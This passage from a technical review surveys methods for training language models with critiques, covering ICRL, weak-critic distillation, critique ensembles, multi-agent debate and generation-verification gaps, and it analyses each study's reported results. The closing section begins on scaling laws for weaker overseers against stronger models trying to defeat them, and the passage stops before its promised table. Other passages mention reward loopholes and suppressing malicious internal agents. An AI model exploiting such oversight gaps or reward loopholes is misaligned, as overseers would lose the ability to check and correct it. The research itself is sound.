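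The tokens after the check keep more of their training signal, because the model calculates each token's probability from the text before it. Once the line testing for an empty list is in place, "return None" is likely with or without the critique, so its weight is close to 1. The model is therefore trained strongly to complete the check but only weakly to start it.

The exact correction for sampling from the wrong distribution multiplies the ratios of all the tokens together. If twenty tokens each had a ratio of 0.75, the whole answer would get a weight of about 0.003, and the model would learn almost nothing from it. Weighting each token separately avoids this, but it only approximates training on the model's unaided behaviour.

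The average weight began below 1 and rose steadily during training. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the solver was absorbing the corrections. The weight would also rise if the tips had less influence on the solver, but the critic's growing reward makes that less likely.

### What ICRL added

The table shows average scores without critiques. The agent tasks were ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), and questions the model had to research with a search tool.

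| Test and model | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | 52.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

ICRL scores 5 to 8 points higher than GRPO but only 1 to 2 points higher than Critique-GRPO. The agent average counts WebShop twice, once for complete successes and once for partial credit, but counting it once hardly changes the gaps.

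The mathematics comparison is less secure. The GRPO and Critique-GRPO scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, which were based on the model's single most likely answer to each question. ICRL's score on AIME 2024 is 65.1%, which is impossible with only one attempt at each of the test's 30 problems. Lin and colleagues may have averaged several attempts per problem, in which case the table mixes two ways of scoring.

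They also removed two parts of the method, one at a time, from the 8-billion-parameter version. The average across ALFWorld, WebShop, the search questions and mathematics fell from 69.8 to 68.4 without the separate baselines, and to 67.8 without the token weight. Critique-GRPO averaged 68.4 on the same tasks, so ICRL without the token weight was no better than its main rival. They didn't test a version with a frozen critic, so we can't tell how much the critic's training contributed.

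The two methods apply opposite rules to the tokens that depend most on the critique. Critique-GRPO trains harder on tokens that are unlikely without the critique, while ICRL trains less on tokens that the critique made likely. Each rule improved the system it was designed for, but neither paper tested the other's rule. The better choice may depend on what the critiques contain. A model has little reason to learn a hint about one house, but it should learn a method for solving a type of equation, even one it would never have thought of itself. This can't be the full explanation, though, because ICRL's rule also raised the mathematics average by 1.1 points.

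ICRL didn't transfer all of the critic's benefit to the solver. When the trained 8-billion-parameter solver could read tips from its own critic, its success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.0% on ALFWorld and from 76.0% to 78.5% on WebShop. Part of this gain may come from having a second attempt. If the critic is called only after a failure, as in training, the second attempt can't lower the score. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in earlier studies of self-correction. A separate 20-billion-parameter critic also brought the solver to 95.0% on ALFWorld, but its critiques averaged 922 tokens, compared with 57 for the trained critic's tips.

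### Learning from a weaker critic

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, published at a workshop in 2026, avoids training on revisions altogether. Its method, on-policy critique distillation, starts with the strong model's own answer and a weaker model's critique of it. The strong model then plays two parts. As the teacher it reads the question and the critique, and as the student it reads only the question. Both go through the original answer token by token and predict what should come next at each point. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by reducing

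loss = sum over tokens of KL(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Critique-RL used to measure drift. Take the averaging function, just after its first line. Suppose the student gives "return" a probability of 0.9 and "if" 0.1, while the teacher, having read about the empty list, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at this point is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

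The divergence is zero where the critique doesn't change the prediction, so the correction is largest where the critique matters most. ICRL, by contrast, would give this "if" very little weight. The student also trains on text it wrote without help, so there is no mismatch between its training answers and those it writes later.

But the teacher can still pass on information that the student has no access to. If the critique included the potato's location, the teacher would predict "fridge", and the student would learn to guess it. This is less of a danger with a weak critic, which often can't solve the problem and can only suggest a direction, such as checking a missing condition.

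The researchers first tested whether weak critiques help a strong model that isn't being trained. They used GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (instructions about the form of a reply) and 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. On GPQA Diamond and IFEval, a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised one with 14 billion, both from Microsoft's Phi-4 family. On AIME, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B. The last two columns of the table show how often at least one of several final answers was correct.

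| Test | One answer, no critique (%) | One revision after a critique (%) | Any of 16 answers, no critique (%) | Any of 8 revisions after critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

With a single critique, the strong model solved two more AIME problems, 45 instead of 43. The last two columns make a fairer comparison because the model writes 16 answers in both, as eight revisions also require eight first answers. In that comparison, critiques improved the results on two tests, but the model solved one fewer problem on AIME.

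Only IFEval shows a large gain, and much of it may depend little on the content of the critiques. The researchers took critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. With 16 revisions, the model still scored 88.0% on IFEval with these harmful critiques, compared with 90.8% with the usual ones and 77.8% with none. The model may have mostly needed a prompt to reread the instructions and try again, but the paper has no test in which the strong model revises without a critique or criticises itself. On GPQA Diamond, the content clearly mattered, since the model scored 90.4% with the usual critiques and 83.3% with the harmful ones, slightly worse than with no critique.

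The next table shows accuracy after training, averaged over eight answers per question, with no critique during the test. The science experiments used smaller models (Qwen3-4B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic) and a test of 121 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set.

| Test | Before training (%) | Best point in training (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
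| GPQA | 38.2 | 42.7 | 39.3 |

On IFEval, the trained model kept about two thirds of the ten-point gain that critiques had given the untrained one. This comparison is inexact because the researchers fine-tuned the critic before using it in training. On GPQA, most of the gain had disappeared by the end of training. The 42.7% score is the best of ten checks on the same 121 questions, so it probably overstates what the model learned. The model also had only 129 training questions to learn from.

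### Does this work without reliable labels?

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* presents its method as scalable oversight for cases where the supervisor is too weak to label or judge the answers. The weak model never has to give the right answer, but the method still needs a way to tell whether the strong model's revised answers are correct. Before training on a critique, the researchers have the strong model revise its answer, and they keep the critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

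The filter is hard to drop because the harmful critiques did so much damage on GPQA Diamond. The filter also has the same loophole as r_revision, so only the relevance check can remove a false objection that the strong model ignored. To support the claim about oversight, the weak model itself would have to decide which revisions to trust.

A developer who has the correct answers could use them for ordinary reinforcement learning instead, but the paper doesn't compare its method with any other form of training. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this comparison when they trained Qwen3-8B on revisions from a weaker model that had been told the right answers. The trained model averaged 65.6%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. Help from a weaker model can therefore improve results slightly even when the answers are known.

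### Criticism as a training exercise

The methods so far use critiques to improve particular answers. Another approach trains the model to critique work by other people or models, in the hope that it will also get better at solving problems. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), the model reads a question and an answer that may be wrong, and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique. When tested, it solves new problems directly. The paper reports gains of 4% to 10% over ordinary fine-tuning on six mathematics benchmarks.

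Zhang and colleagues included critique fine-tuning among their baselines and found a less consistent benefit. On the Qwen2.5 model, it averaged 34.8%, against 33.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions. On Qwen3-8B, which already writes long chains of reasoning, it averaged 54.2%, against 56.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. GRPO beat both methods by a wide margin on each model. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used different training data, so their results don't refute the original finding.

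Better critiques in the training data may improve a model's corrections without improving its first answers. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared fine-tuning a model on its own critiques with fine-tuning it on critiques by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On AIME 2024, both versions solved 7 of 30 problems at the first attempt. After one round of written self-correction, the version trained on its own critiques had solved 10 and the version trained on R1's had solved 12. A difference of two problems is weak evidence either way. In another comparison, the paper reports higher first-attempt accuracy from R1's critiques.

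*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In a fifth of the training examples, the model reads a programming problem and a finished program, writes a critique and ends with a verdict of true or false. The reward, r_verdict, depends only on whether the verdict is right. In the remaining examples, the model writes programs, and its reward is the share of tests they pass. The programs it judged came from a model that solved fewer of the problems than the model being trained, so it wasn't copying a stronger teacher.

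The table shows average scores on a group of programming benchmarks. The models wrote the programs without outside critique, and each trained version used the same total number of training examples.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| Writing programs only | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| 20% critiques | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| 50% critiques | 46.2 | – |
| 100% critiques | 44.5 | – |

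Replacing some of the practice in writing programs with practice in judging them raised the model's average score for writing programs by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Training the smaller model only on critiques left it slightly worse than no training, so judging works as a supplement to writing practice rather than a substitute. With the mixed training, the smaller model also averaged 52.8% on four types of logic puzzle, compared with 48.8% after training only on writing programs. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks in the programming average, but the programming advantage is still 1.2 and 1.9 points without that benchmark.

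The labels in this exercise were rough. Ruan and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some correct programs timed out on some tests. An averaging function that fails only on an empty list might pass 29 of 30 tests and be labeled "true". A critic that pointed out this failure and answered "false" would then receive no reward.

They then tested whether the model could judge its own finished work. The 4-billion-parameter version wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and criticised each one 64 times, and the researchers selected the program with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve the results. They think the model had learned to criticise its ideas while reasoning, before settling on an answer, and could do little criticism once the reasoning was gone.

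The model trained with the critique exercise wrote longer reasoning than the one trained only on programs, which fits this account. But longer reasoning can help by itself. When the researchers made the critique-trained model continue thinking for four more rounds, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 59.0% to 62.0%. They didn't compare the two models at equal reasoning length, so some of the benefit of the critique exercise may come from teaching the model to think for longer.

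## Should several models be kept as an ensemble or distilled into one?

Developers can collect criticism from several critics at once, or have several models answer a question and revise after reading one another's answers. Such a group is an ensemble, and its members may be different models or repeated runs of the same one. An ensemble takes several times as much compute to run as a single model, so researchers have tried to distil whole groups into one model, as others have distilled single critiques. How useful the ensemble is, and what distillation might lose, depend largely on whether its members make different mistakes.

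### What extra critics can catch

Suppose three critics check every answer, and a developer rejects any answer that at least one of them flags. Each critic misses 30% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, 0.3³ = 2.7% of flawed answers get past all three.

Now suppose that 20% of the flawed answers contain a fault that none of the critics can detect. Each critic still misses 30% overall, so it misses 12.5% of the flawed answers outside this blind spot. Together they miss

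0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

Adding more critics with the same blind spot can't bring this below 20%. Three critics with independent false alarms reject 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of correct answers. The table shows how many of 50 correct and 50 flawed answers the developer would accept.

| Critics | Correct answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Flawed share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 15 | 25% |
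| Three, with independent errors | 36.5 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Three, with a shared blind spot | 36.5 | 10.1 | 22% |

If the critics share a blind spot, the two extra critics lower the flawed share only from 25% to 22%, and the developer loses eight or nine more correct answers. The loss would be smaller if the critics also tended to raise the same false alarms.

Rejecting an answer only when most critics flag it would avoid most false alarms, but it works badly for faults that are hard to detect. If each of three critics independently has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, at least one detects it 27% of the time, but at least two detect it only 2.8% of the time, which is worse than using a single critic.

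Majority votes on answers also lose value when members share errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of members:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the actual number of members, and ρ is the highest correlation between any two members' choices of the same answer. ρ is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always agree. Five members with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more members with the same correlation can't make the ensemble worth more than two independent ones.

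The formula comes from an upper bound on a vote's error rate, and the bound is too loose to predict real error rates in small groups. For five independent members that each choose correctly between two answers 70% of the time, the bound is 2.5, although a probability can't exceed 1, and the actual error rate is about 16%. The formula is still a useful guide to how quickly extra members stop helping.

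### Rejecting a proof after any objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the strict rule on mathematical proofs. In their simplest version, one model checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. Adding more checks kept improving the results under this rule, but changed almost nothing under a majority vote among the same checks.

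Progressive verification is a version that uses less compute. It starts with one check of the whole proof. If the model finds no error, it checks each half separately, and then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so obviously bad proofs need few checks. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on 300 solutions to olympiad-level problems.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
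|---|---|---|
| One check | 92.3% | 67.5% |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85.7% | 84.2% |

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the checks fail together. A single check missed 32.5% of the flawed proofs. The progressive version, which checks each line of a proof up to three times, missed 15.8%. Three independent checks with the same miss rate as the single check would have missed only 0.325³ ≈ 3.4%. The higher rate could be explained if every check missed the same 15% or so of the flawed proofs. The estimate is crude, because checking a short passage differs from checking a whole proof, and short proofs get fewer checks.

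All of these checks came from one model. Using models from different companies should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In Moshkov and colleagues' olympiad run, for example, the panel of outside models overestimated the score by about as much as the system's own verifier did.

Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that progressive verification had rejected but human graders had marked correct, and found that some contained real errors the graders had missed.

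| Model | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, the strict rule therefore rejects fewer correct proofs than one would expect from the benchmark scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, most objections were wrong, and more checks would produce more wrong objections.

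To account for computation, Huang, Tang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the cost of the tokens each method used. Progressive verification did better than both repeating the same check and having GPT-5-mini reason for longer in a single check.

### Fine-tuning separate generators and critics

Repeated runs of one model differ only by chance, but training can make the members of a group differ more. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, start with identical copies of a model and train each on different data. Three copies become generators, which write the first answers. Three others become critics, which each read the group's answers and write a new answer. A majority vote among the new answers decides the result. The process is cooperative, unlike adversarial debate before a judge.

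The method needs no answer key, because it treats the group's final majority answer as correct. Each copy then learns from its own work:

- A generator trains on its first answers that match the final majority.
- A critic trains on exchanges that end in the majority answer. Some begin with a different answer, so the critic learns to correct mistakes, and others begin with the majority answer, so it learns to leave correct answers alone.

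Suppose the generators answer 12, 12 and 15, and the group settles on 12. The copy that answered 15 adds nothing to its generator's training data, but if it switched to 12, its critic trains on the exchange as an example of a successful correction. If 15 was right, the critic learns to abandon a correct answer. Errors that most of the group share therefore enter the training data as correct answers.

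Subramaniam and colleagues repeated this cycle five times on competition mathematics problems, using 500 for training. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and from 22.5% to 28.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. When they trained a single copy on the majority answers instead, its accuracy stopped improving after one cycle and then fell. They attribute this to a loss of diversity in the copy's responses.

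The method beat majority voting and ordinary multi-agent debate, but the vote used less computation. It drew on three answers, while a two-round debate among three agents needs at least six, plus summaries of the answers. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 solved 46.8% of the problems with one answer, 51.4% with the vote and 55.7% with debate. A vote among six answers might have closed some of the gap between voting and debate, since voting beat debate at equal computation in the 2023 study by Huang, Chen and colleagues.

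*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* also trains on exchanges between models, but uses reinforcement learning. It reports that several rounds of debate give a richer training signal than one round of majority voting. Extra rounds produce extra answers, so the same question about computation arises.

### Rewarding critics for beating the generators

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) kept the division between generators and critics but trained both by reinforcement learning against an answer key. It also greatly reduced the storage the group needs by making each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared, frozen model. Six adapters add about 110 million parameters to the shared model's 1.78 billion, or roughly 6%. A mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, could hold the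 separate roles in a similar way.

The generators train first, each on its own 7,500 mathematics problems. The critics then train on problems that come with the generators' answers. Leaving out a small bonus for short answers, a critic's advantage is

2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × share of generators that were right

A correct critic gets +2 if all three generators failed, about +0.67 if two of them succeeded, and 0 if all three succeeded. A wrong critic gets 0 if all the generators failed and −2 if they all succeeded. Pulici and colleagues intended this scoring to teach critics to correct the generators instead of copying them.

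The standard theory behind these methods suggests that the effect will be modest. The generators' accuracy on a question is already fixed when the critic answers, so subtracting it changes how noisy the training signal is but not its average direction. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average score of the critic's own attempts, so the two versions differ mainly in noise and in how heavily they weight each question.

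The results fit that expectation. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In the exchanges, three critics revise after reading three generators' answers, and the score is the average accuracy of the critics' answers.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, single answer | 36.1 |
| Original model in all six roles | 39.9 |
| Trained generators, single answer | 36.7 |
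| Trained group, critics trained with ordinary GRPO | 41.1 |
| Trained group, one generator and one critic copied three times | 41.3 |
| Trained group, full method | 41.9 |

Exchanging answers raised the original model's accuracy by 3.8 points, and training added another 2.0. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 0.8 points and copied members by 0.6, margins too small to rule out chance. The group was trained only once, so the experiment does not show whether diversity would survive several rounds, which was the main attraction of multi-agent fine-tuning.

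Pulici and colleagues also report that their critics turned a wrong consensus into a right answer on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model they tested. But Open-RS2, another version of the same base model with no training as a critic, did so on 19.3%. The most accurate model, DeepScaleR, had the lowest rate at 16.9%, probably because its first answers left fewer errors to correct. The rate is therefore weak evidence of a special ability to criticise.

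The group generated about 34,000 tokens per question. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with majority voting using the same number of tokens, so a developer can't tell from these results whether using those tokens for critics works better than generating more independent answers. They suggest distilling the exchange into a single model to reduce the computation required.

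### Distilling a group into one model

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, did this with exchanges among five copies of a larger model, the teacher. The copies answer a question and revise for up to three rounds. An automatic check against the answer key then keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer, with a preference for cases where a copy corrected itself. A student model learns from this material in one of three ways:

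- Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce successful reasoning together with the final answer.
- Data augmentation gives the student several correct solutions to each problem, chosen because they take different routes.
- Process-aware distillation trains a separate model to score individual steps, with higher scores for steps that agree with the group's consensus. The student then trains with GRPO, using those scores as its reward.

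Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8% over the untrained student, which leaves the trained student slightly behind the full group. The gain varies greatly between students. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems after training on the same kind of problem with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuning on reasoning | Data augmentation | Process-aware distillation |
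|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Process-aware distillation is the only method that improved all five students, and Luo and colleagues recommend it for its consistency. On this test, though, data augmentation had the larger average gain, 5.0 points compared with 3.3. It also takes far less compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter student took about 8 hours on one H100 chip with data augmentation and about 20 hours on eight chips with process-aware distillation, not counting the compute used to generate the exchanges.

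Gemma 7B accounts for much of the average. It gained 5 points even from training on answers without reasoning, which lowered the other four students' scores. Almost any training on these problems could apparently improve it a lot.

The teacher is also four times the size of the largest student, so the student may be benefiting from the teacher's greater math ability and not from the exchange of criticism. The cleanest test is to use the same model as teacher and student. When Qwen3-8B learned from a group of its own copies, its GSM8K score went from 88.2% to 87.1% with fine-tuning on reasoning, 86.4% with data augmentation and 88.4% with process-aware distillation. The only gain is about three questions out of 1,319. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on this test, but it had more on medical exam questions, where it started at 59.7% and training on the same kind of question raised its score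 to 59.8% at best.

Two other comparisons suggest that the exchange between the teacher's copies itself adds little. A student trained on its own attempts, without a group as its teacher, gained 0.99% on GSM8K, compared with 1.62% for process-aware distillation. Luo and colleagues also report improvements when the copies answered without reading one another's work.

There is some evidence that the students learned to check themselves. Luo and colleagues had another model rate a student's reasoning before and after process-aware distillation. The student's score for checking intermediate results rose from 2.41 to 4.07, and its score for locating errors rose from 1.97 to 2.78. But these ratings measure how the reasoning looks to another model, and a student can imitate checking without catching more mistakes.

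In the paper's example, a child has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. The untrained model correctly reaches a total of 27, then gives 24 as the answer and recalculates repeatedly. The distilled model answers 27 and stops. However, all five members of the group had also reached 27 independently, so this example shows the distilled model learning to keep the result of a sound calculation, not to use criticism.

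The main baselines in *AgentArk* are a single answer from the student and the full group exchange. It would be fairer to compare the group with a vote over the same number of answers from the student, and to compare the distilled student with one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same amount of computation.

### Separate perspectives inside one model

Distilling a group into one model might merge its members into a single way of thinking, or it might preserve their different perspectives inside the new model. In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) looked for evidence that the perspectives are preserved. They first fine-tuned a model to learn the structure of a debate between several agents. They then trained it to carry out the debate internally, using rewards that changed during training and a limit on output length.

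The resulting models matched or beat explicit multi-agent debate on several benchmarks while using up to 93% fewer tokens. At the maximum reduction, a model would use 700 tokens where a debate uses 10,000. A developer could then generate about 14 answers with the tokens needed for one debate and take a vote among them, which might work better than accepting a single answer.

Yi and colleagues used activation steering to look for the separate perspectives. Activations are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally, and steering adds a pattern to them or subtracts one to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The researchers found patterns corresponding to particular agents in the debate. They also trained models on debates that included malicious agents, then suppressed those agents by steering against their patterns. This reduced the harmful behaviour and damaged general performance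 less than steering did in models without this training.

If a critic's perspective survives in this way, a developer might be able to strengthen it when accuracy matters most. But perspectives with separate patterns can still share the same errors. The internal agents share nearly all of the model's knowledge, so a fact that the model has wrong will probably be wrong from every perspective, whereas an outside critic may have learned something different.

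### Training one model to weigh rival answers

Liu and colleagues, whose formula appeared earlier, train a single model both to answer questions and to judge between conflicting answers. Their method, self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL), works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and each earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't.
2. The method picks two of the answers. The better version of SDRL picks one with the most common result and one with the second most common, so that they disagree.
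3. The model reads one as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks it to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps and give a final answer.
4. These final answers earn the same reward, and the model trains on both the first and the final answers.

The order of the two answers is random. If the most common answer always came first, the model could learn to choose the first answer, since the most common one is usually right. As with CTRL, a bad objection that leads to the right answer still earns the full reward.

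The method rests on a theoretical account of when debate helps. Let p be an agent's probability of giving the right answer. If its peers are on average exactly as likely to be right, then after one round of reading their answers

expected new p = p + δ / (S + C)

δ measures how much the agent's own critique favours the right answer beyond its existing belief, S is the weight of the evidence it has already absorbed, and C is the weight of the new evidence. If δ is zero, reading other answers doesn't make an agent more accurate on average, and any improvement comes from the vote at the end. SDRL is designed to make δ positive. Even if δ is positive, S grows with every round, so each round helps less. The agents' answers also become more alike, which raises ρ and weakens the vote. In the experiments, accuracy on three of four benchmarks rose in the early rounds of debate and then fell.

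The table shows the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the four mathematics benchmarks. The comparison model was trained only to answer, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

| How the model answers | DAPO (%) | SDRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Vote among 5 answers | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| 5 answers, one round of debate, then a vote | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Vote among 32 answers (4 on the easiest benchmark) | 58.0 | 65.0 |

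Without training for debate, the model did slightly worse after reading other answers, even though the extra round doubled the number of answers it wrote. After SDRL, a round of debate raised the vote's score by 4.9 points. In a separate test, another model scored the critiques of a 4-billion-parameter model, and the average rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 9, which is still poor.

The debate uses ten answers and the smaller vote only five, so the 4.9 points overstate the benefit of debate. The larger vote scored higher than the debate, but it used about three times as many answers on the harder benchmarks. A vote among ten answers would show whether debate beats voting when both use the same number. The researchers also used different software for the debates and for the vote among 32, so comparisons between those rows are less reliable.

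SDRL also uses more training computation than DAPO, because the model has to write the second set of answers. To check whether this explained the gains, Liu and colleagues stopped SDRL early on the 4-billion-parameter model, so that it used fewer training resources than DAPO. This shortened version scored 55.8% after debate, compared with 52.9% for DAPO, so practice in weighing answers seems to help with debate. But with only a vote among five answers and no debate, it scored 51.8% and DAPO 52.8%. The evidence that SDRL makes a model better at answering alone is weaker, because that advantage appeared only with the longer training.

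Liu and colleagues also tried groups that mixed different models. Five copies of the 4-billion-parameter SDRL model reached 57.7% after debate, and replacing two of them with the DAPO version lowered the score to 56.9%. Among models without SDRL, five copies of the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.9%, and replacing two with an older 3-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 52.4%. In both cases the replacements were weaker, and any diversity they added didn't make up for that. A developer who wants a second model because it makes different mistakes probably needs one that is nearly as good as the first.

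## Does self-critique keep working as models grow stronger and tasks harder to check?

The developer of the strongest available model may have no other model nearly as good, so the critic must be either a weaker model or the same model in another role. Whether that works depends on how fast models get better at checking answers compared with producing them, and on whether anything outside the model can confirm the critic's verdicts. For a supervisor, it also matters how much of the criticism people can still read.

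### Whether the gap grows with the model

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap in base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to follow instructions or reason at length. On mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute, as long as the model explained its reasoning before scoring an answer. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

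Arithmetic explains part of this difference. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and we keep only the answers it accepts. The first two rows of the table use this checker with a weaker and a stronger proposer. In the third row, the checker is more lenient.

| Proposer's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
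|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 77.1% | 17.1 points | 43% |
| 90% | 40% | 95.3% | 5.3 points | 53% |
| 90% | 80% | 91.0% | 1.0 point | 10% |

The relative gap rises from the first row to the second even though the checker hasn't improved, so a rising relative gap is weak evidence that larger models are better critics. It does show that their checking hasn't become much more lenient, because that would shrink both gaps, as in the third row.

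Models with reasoning training look more like the third row. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the absolute gap, which they call verifier gain. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, a little from being checked by another model from the same family, and the most from being checked by a model from a different family. Reasoning training made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

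One explanation is that these models already check their work while they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and corrects 70 of them as it works. The remaining 30 are the kind it tends to miss, so it will probably miss most of them again on a second look. In that case the gap has closed because the first answer already includes the benefit of criticism, which is the aim of internalising critique.

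But similar reasoning also seems to matter. The checker accepted more wrong answers the more the solver's answers resembled its own, even when the two models came from different families. The experiment may understate what reasoning models can do, because Lu and colleagues stopped each answer at 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a final result, which could have removed many of the hardest problems.

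Another reason stronger proposers are harder to check is that their wrong solutions contradict themselves less often. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as proposers with 15 as verifiers. Weak proposers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to catch. When a strong proposer overlooked a case early on, the rest of the solution followed consistently from the mistake, and verifiers accepted it more often. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in base models, where the gap grew with the checker's capability and shrank with the proposer's.

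### Tasks that models can't yet check

The gap also depends on the task, and a task that is easy to check in theory may be hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues gave models small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Among the Qwen2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gained accuracy from checking its own answers. Its accuracy was 8.8%, and keeping only the grids it approved raised that by 17 points.

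*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar threshold for models that learn from their own feedback. A one-billion-parameter model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with an answer key. A four-billion-parameter model learned from its own feedback to solve logic puzzles about two or three people who each always lie or always tell the truth. With the same procedure, it learned to solve puzzles with six to eight people only when it was given the correct answers. The paper notes that self-training has worked with smaller models in other studies, so the threshold is not a fixed model size.

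Results for facts differ from those for puzzles. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented statements, such as the claim that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a given cure was right. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but the gap usually closed with more training.

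The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise poorly documented facts. They could recognise but not produce better-documented facts, and they could do both for the best-documented ones. The gap between recognising and producing a fact is therefore a stage in learning that more training data can close.

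This is consistent with Song and colleagues, who found almost no gap on factual questions. They measured whether a model could sort its own answers, and a checker can't select an answer that the model never produces. A model may recognise Hoibalbali when someone else names it and still gain nothing from reviewing its own guesses. This is a reason to prefer a critic that can suggest candidates from elsewhere, such as a search tool or a model trained on different data.

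Updating a model's knowledge creates another problem for self-critique. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A critic that did this would approve an outdated answer from another source, even though it would no longer give that answer itself.

### What the oversight scaling laws predict

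Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger model that was trying to defeat it. They had language models play four games and gave each model Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, then

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

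Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. A model's rating in a game differs from its general ability, which the researchers measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They fitted a line relating game rating to general ability. The line is flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises, and becomes flat again once more ability no longer helps. The table shows the estimated success rate when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

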